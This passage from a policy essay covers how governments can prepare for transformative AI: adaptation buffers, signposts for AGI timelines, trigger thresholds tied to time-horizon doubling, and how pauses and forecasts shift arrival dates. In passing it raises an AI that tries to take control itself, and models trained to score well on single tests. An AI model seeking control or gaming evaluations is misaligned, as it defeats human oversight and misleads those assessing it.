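Once a leading model can do something dangerous, society has limited time to prepare before criminals can do it too. Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer". For cyberattacks, governments could help power and water operators improve their defences, and make sure that defenders are the first to get tools built on the best models. For bioweapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor diseases more closely and prepare to produce vaccines faster. Toner offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field. She thinks the buffer has already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

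*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers become able to build advanced AI, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. It urges governments to also reduce the harm that a given AI ability does once it has spread.

Officials can use Toner's method to decide when to start work on a specific threat, and Korinek's to plan tax and benefit systems, where no single demonstration would show that it was time to act. Neither would be enough if AI advanced very fast. Toner says she wouldn't like our chances if several new threats came within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also doubts that adaptation would protect people from an AI that tried to take control itself, because such a danger doesn't have to spread before it does harm.

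### Signposts

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that would change a forecast or prompt a decision. In January 2025, the technology writer Steve Newman drew up a list of them in *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025). He described the slowest and fastest courses he could defend and looked for signs that would distinguish them. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On his slow course, AI had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. Even on the fast one, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

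| Newman's sign that AGI is near | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving and extends to tasks without clear right answers | Very strong in mathematics, doubtful in messy research work |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Yes, to nearly $1 trillion a year |
| People widely trust agents with long, open-ended tasks | Partly in programming, much less elsewhere |
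| AI fits into a workplace as a new employee would | No |
| A fundamentally new technique appears each year, preferably one for continual learning | No public solution to learning on the job |
| AI speeds up AI research | Yes at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |

The third row draws partly on Wiblin, who reviews experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop. The AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork, and they still struggle. Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

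In the cross-posted version, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026 if AGI was a few years away. By that standard, the signs are now evidence against AGI by about 2029. But Newman allowed that great strengths might make up for one or two weaknesses. His slow scenario, in which larger models brought only modest gains and investors perhaps retreated temporarily, has not come true either.

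Newman thought the speed-up of AI research was probably the most important sign, but he doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. METR's assessment now gives them an estimate, and its figures imply that AI had multiplied the pace at Anthropic by about 1.7. This is surprisingly uninformative, because AI doubles the speed of researchers' work even in Newman's slow scenario. The factor would have to rise well above two to distinguish his two scenarios.

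A good signpost of early arrival is much more likely to appear if transformative AI is coming early than if it is coming late. Continual learning that works in ordinary offices would qualify. More revenue or higher benchmark scores would be weaker evidence, because they are likely in either case. A government also needs signs of late arrival, such as slower growth in chip production while AI's abilities level off, so it can withdraw emergency measures it no longer needs.

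### Tying a trigger to a decision

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for reassessing plans: AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help, and the automation of more than half of AI research. If either happens, officials should revise plans that assume late arrival.

Critics don't want triggers to set off a policy response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy changed little each time. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people then argue about whether AI has reached them, as in the dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

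A trigger can force a decision without dictating what it should be. A law could name the measurement, an independent body to make it, and a minister who must respond within thirty days. The minister would either activate a policy that parliament had already approved or publish reasons for not doing so. The independent body would need access to unreleased models and company records.

The trigger also has to come early enough. If the relevant ability doubles at a steady rate,

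trigger level = level of concern / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose officials want new safeguards in place before AI can complete month-long software tasks (about 167 hours of work) with 80% success, and the safeguards take 18 months to set up. If time horizons double every four months, officials must start work when the horizon reaches about 7 hours. If horizons double every seven months, they can wait until it reaches 28 hours. Todd put the horizon at about three hours in September 2026, so on the faster trend officials would have to start early in 2027.

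Officials would also have to check AI progress often. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research that Claude "leads" rose so quickly this year that a yearly review could have missed most of the change. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time, since companies can train their models to do well on any single test.

### When policy moves the date

Governments can prepare for transformative AI, but they and the AI companies also influence when it arrives. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He has asked for "an extra year or two". OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, the Associated Press reported, the company said it would pause training of its most capable models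 until it was confident in additional safeguards.

The US government has refused to slow AI development. According to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. He and the heads of six technology companies also signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

Delaying transformative AI by a year or two could help a lot. Under Kokotajlo's forecast at the start of 2026, an institute that begins useful work in January 2033 has a 37% chance of doing so before TED-AI arrives. If a slowdown delayed every date in the forecast by two years, that chance would rise to about 50%. The extra time helps only if people use it, and a government that relaxed because of the delay could end up no better prepared.

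A pause by one company delays the arrival of transformative AI only if that company would otherwise have got there first, or if its rivals slow down too. Factories keep producing chips during a pause in training, so the company may make up some of the lost progress afterwards. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors, and that governments face a similar choice if they think other countries won't slow down.

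Forecasts can also change the arrival date. Gordon Moore said that his prediction about computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company tried to keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasts of early AGI may likewise attract money and talent that bring it closer. They may also alarm governments into regulating it. If a forecast of arrival in 2028 led to a two-year pause, AGI would not arrive in 2028, and the public might conclude that the forecasters had been wrong.

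Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether she could change it. She needs to know how the dates would differ under different policies. The AI Futures Project now publishes dates that assume no government slows AI down, which fits the present American position. A second set that assumed a slowdown of the length Amodei wants would help officials judge whether such a slowdown was worthwhile.
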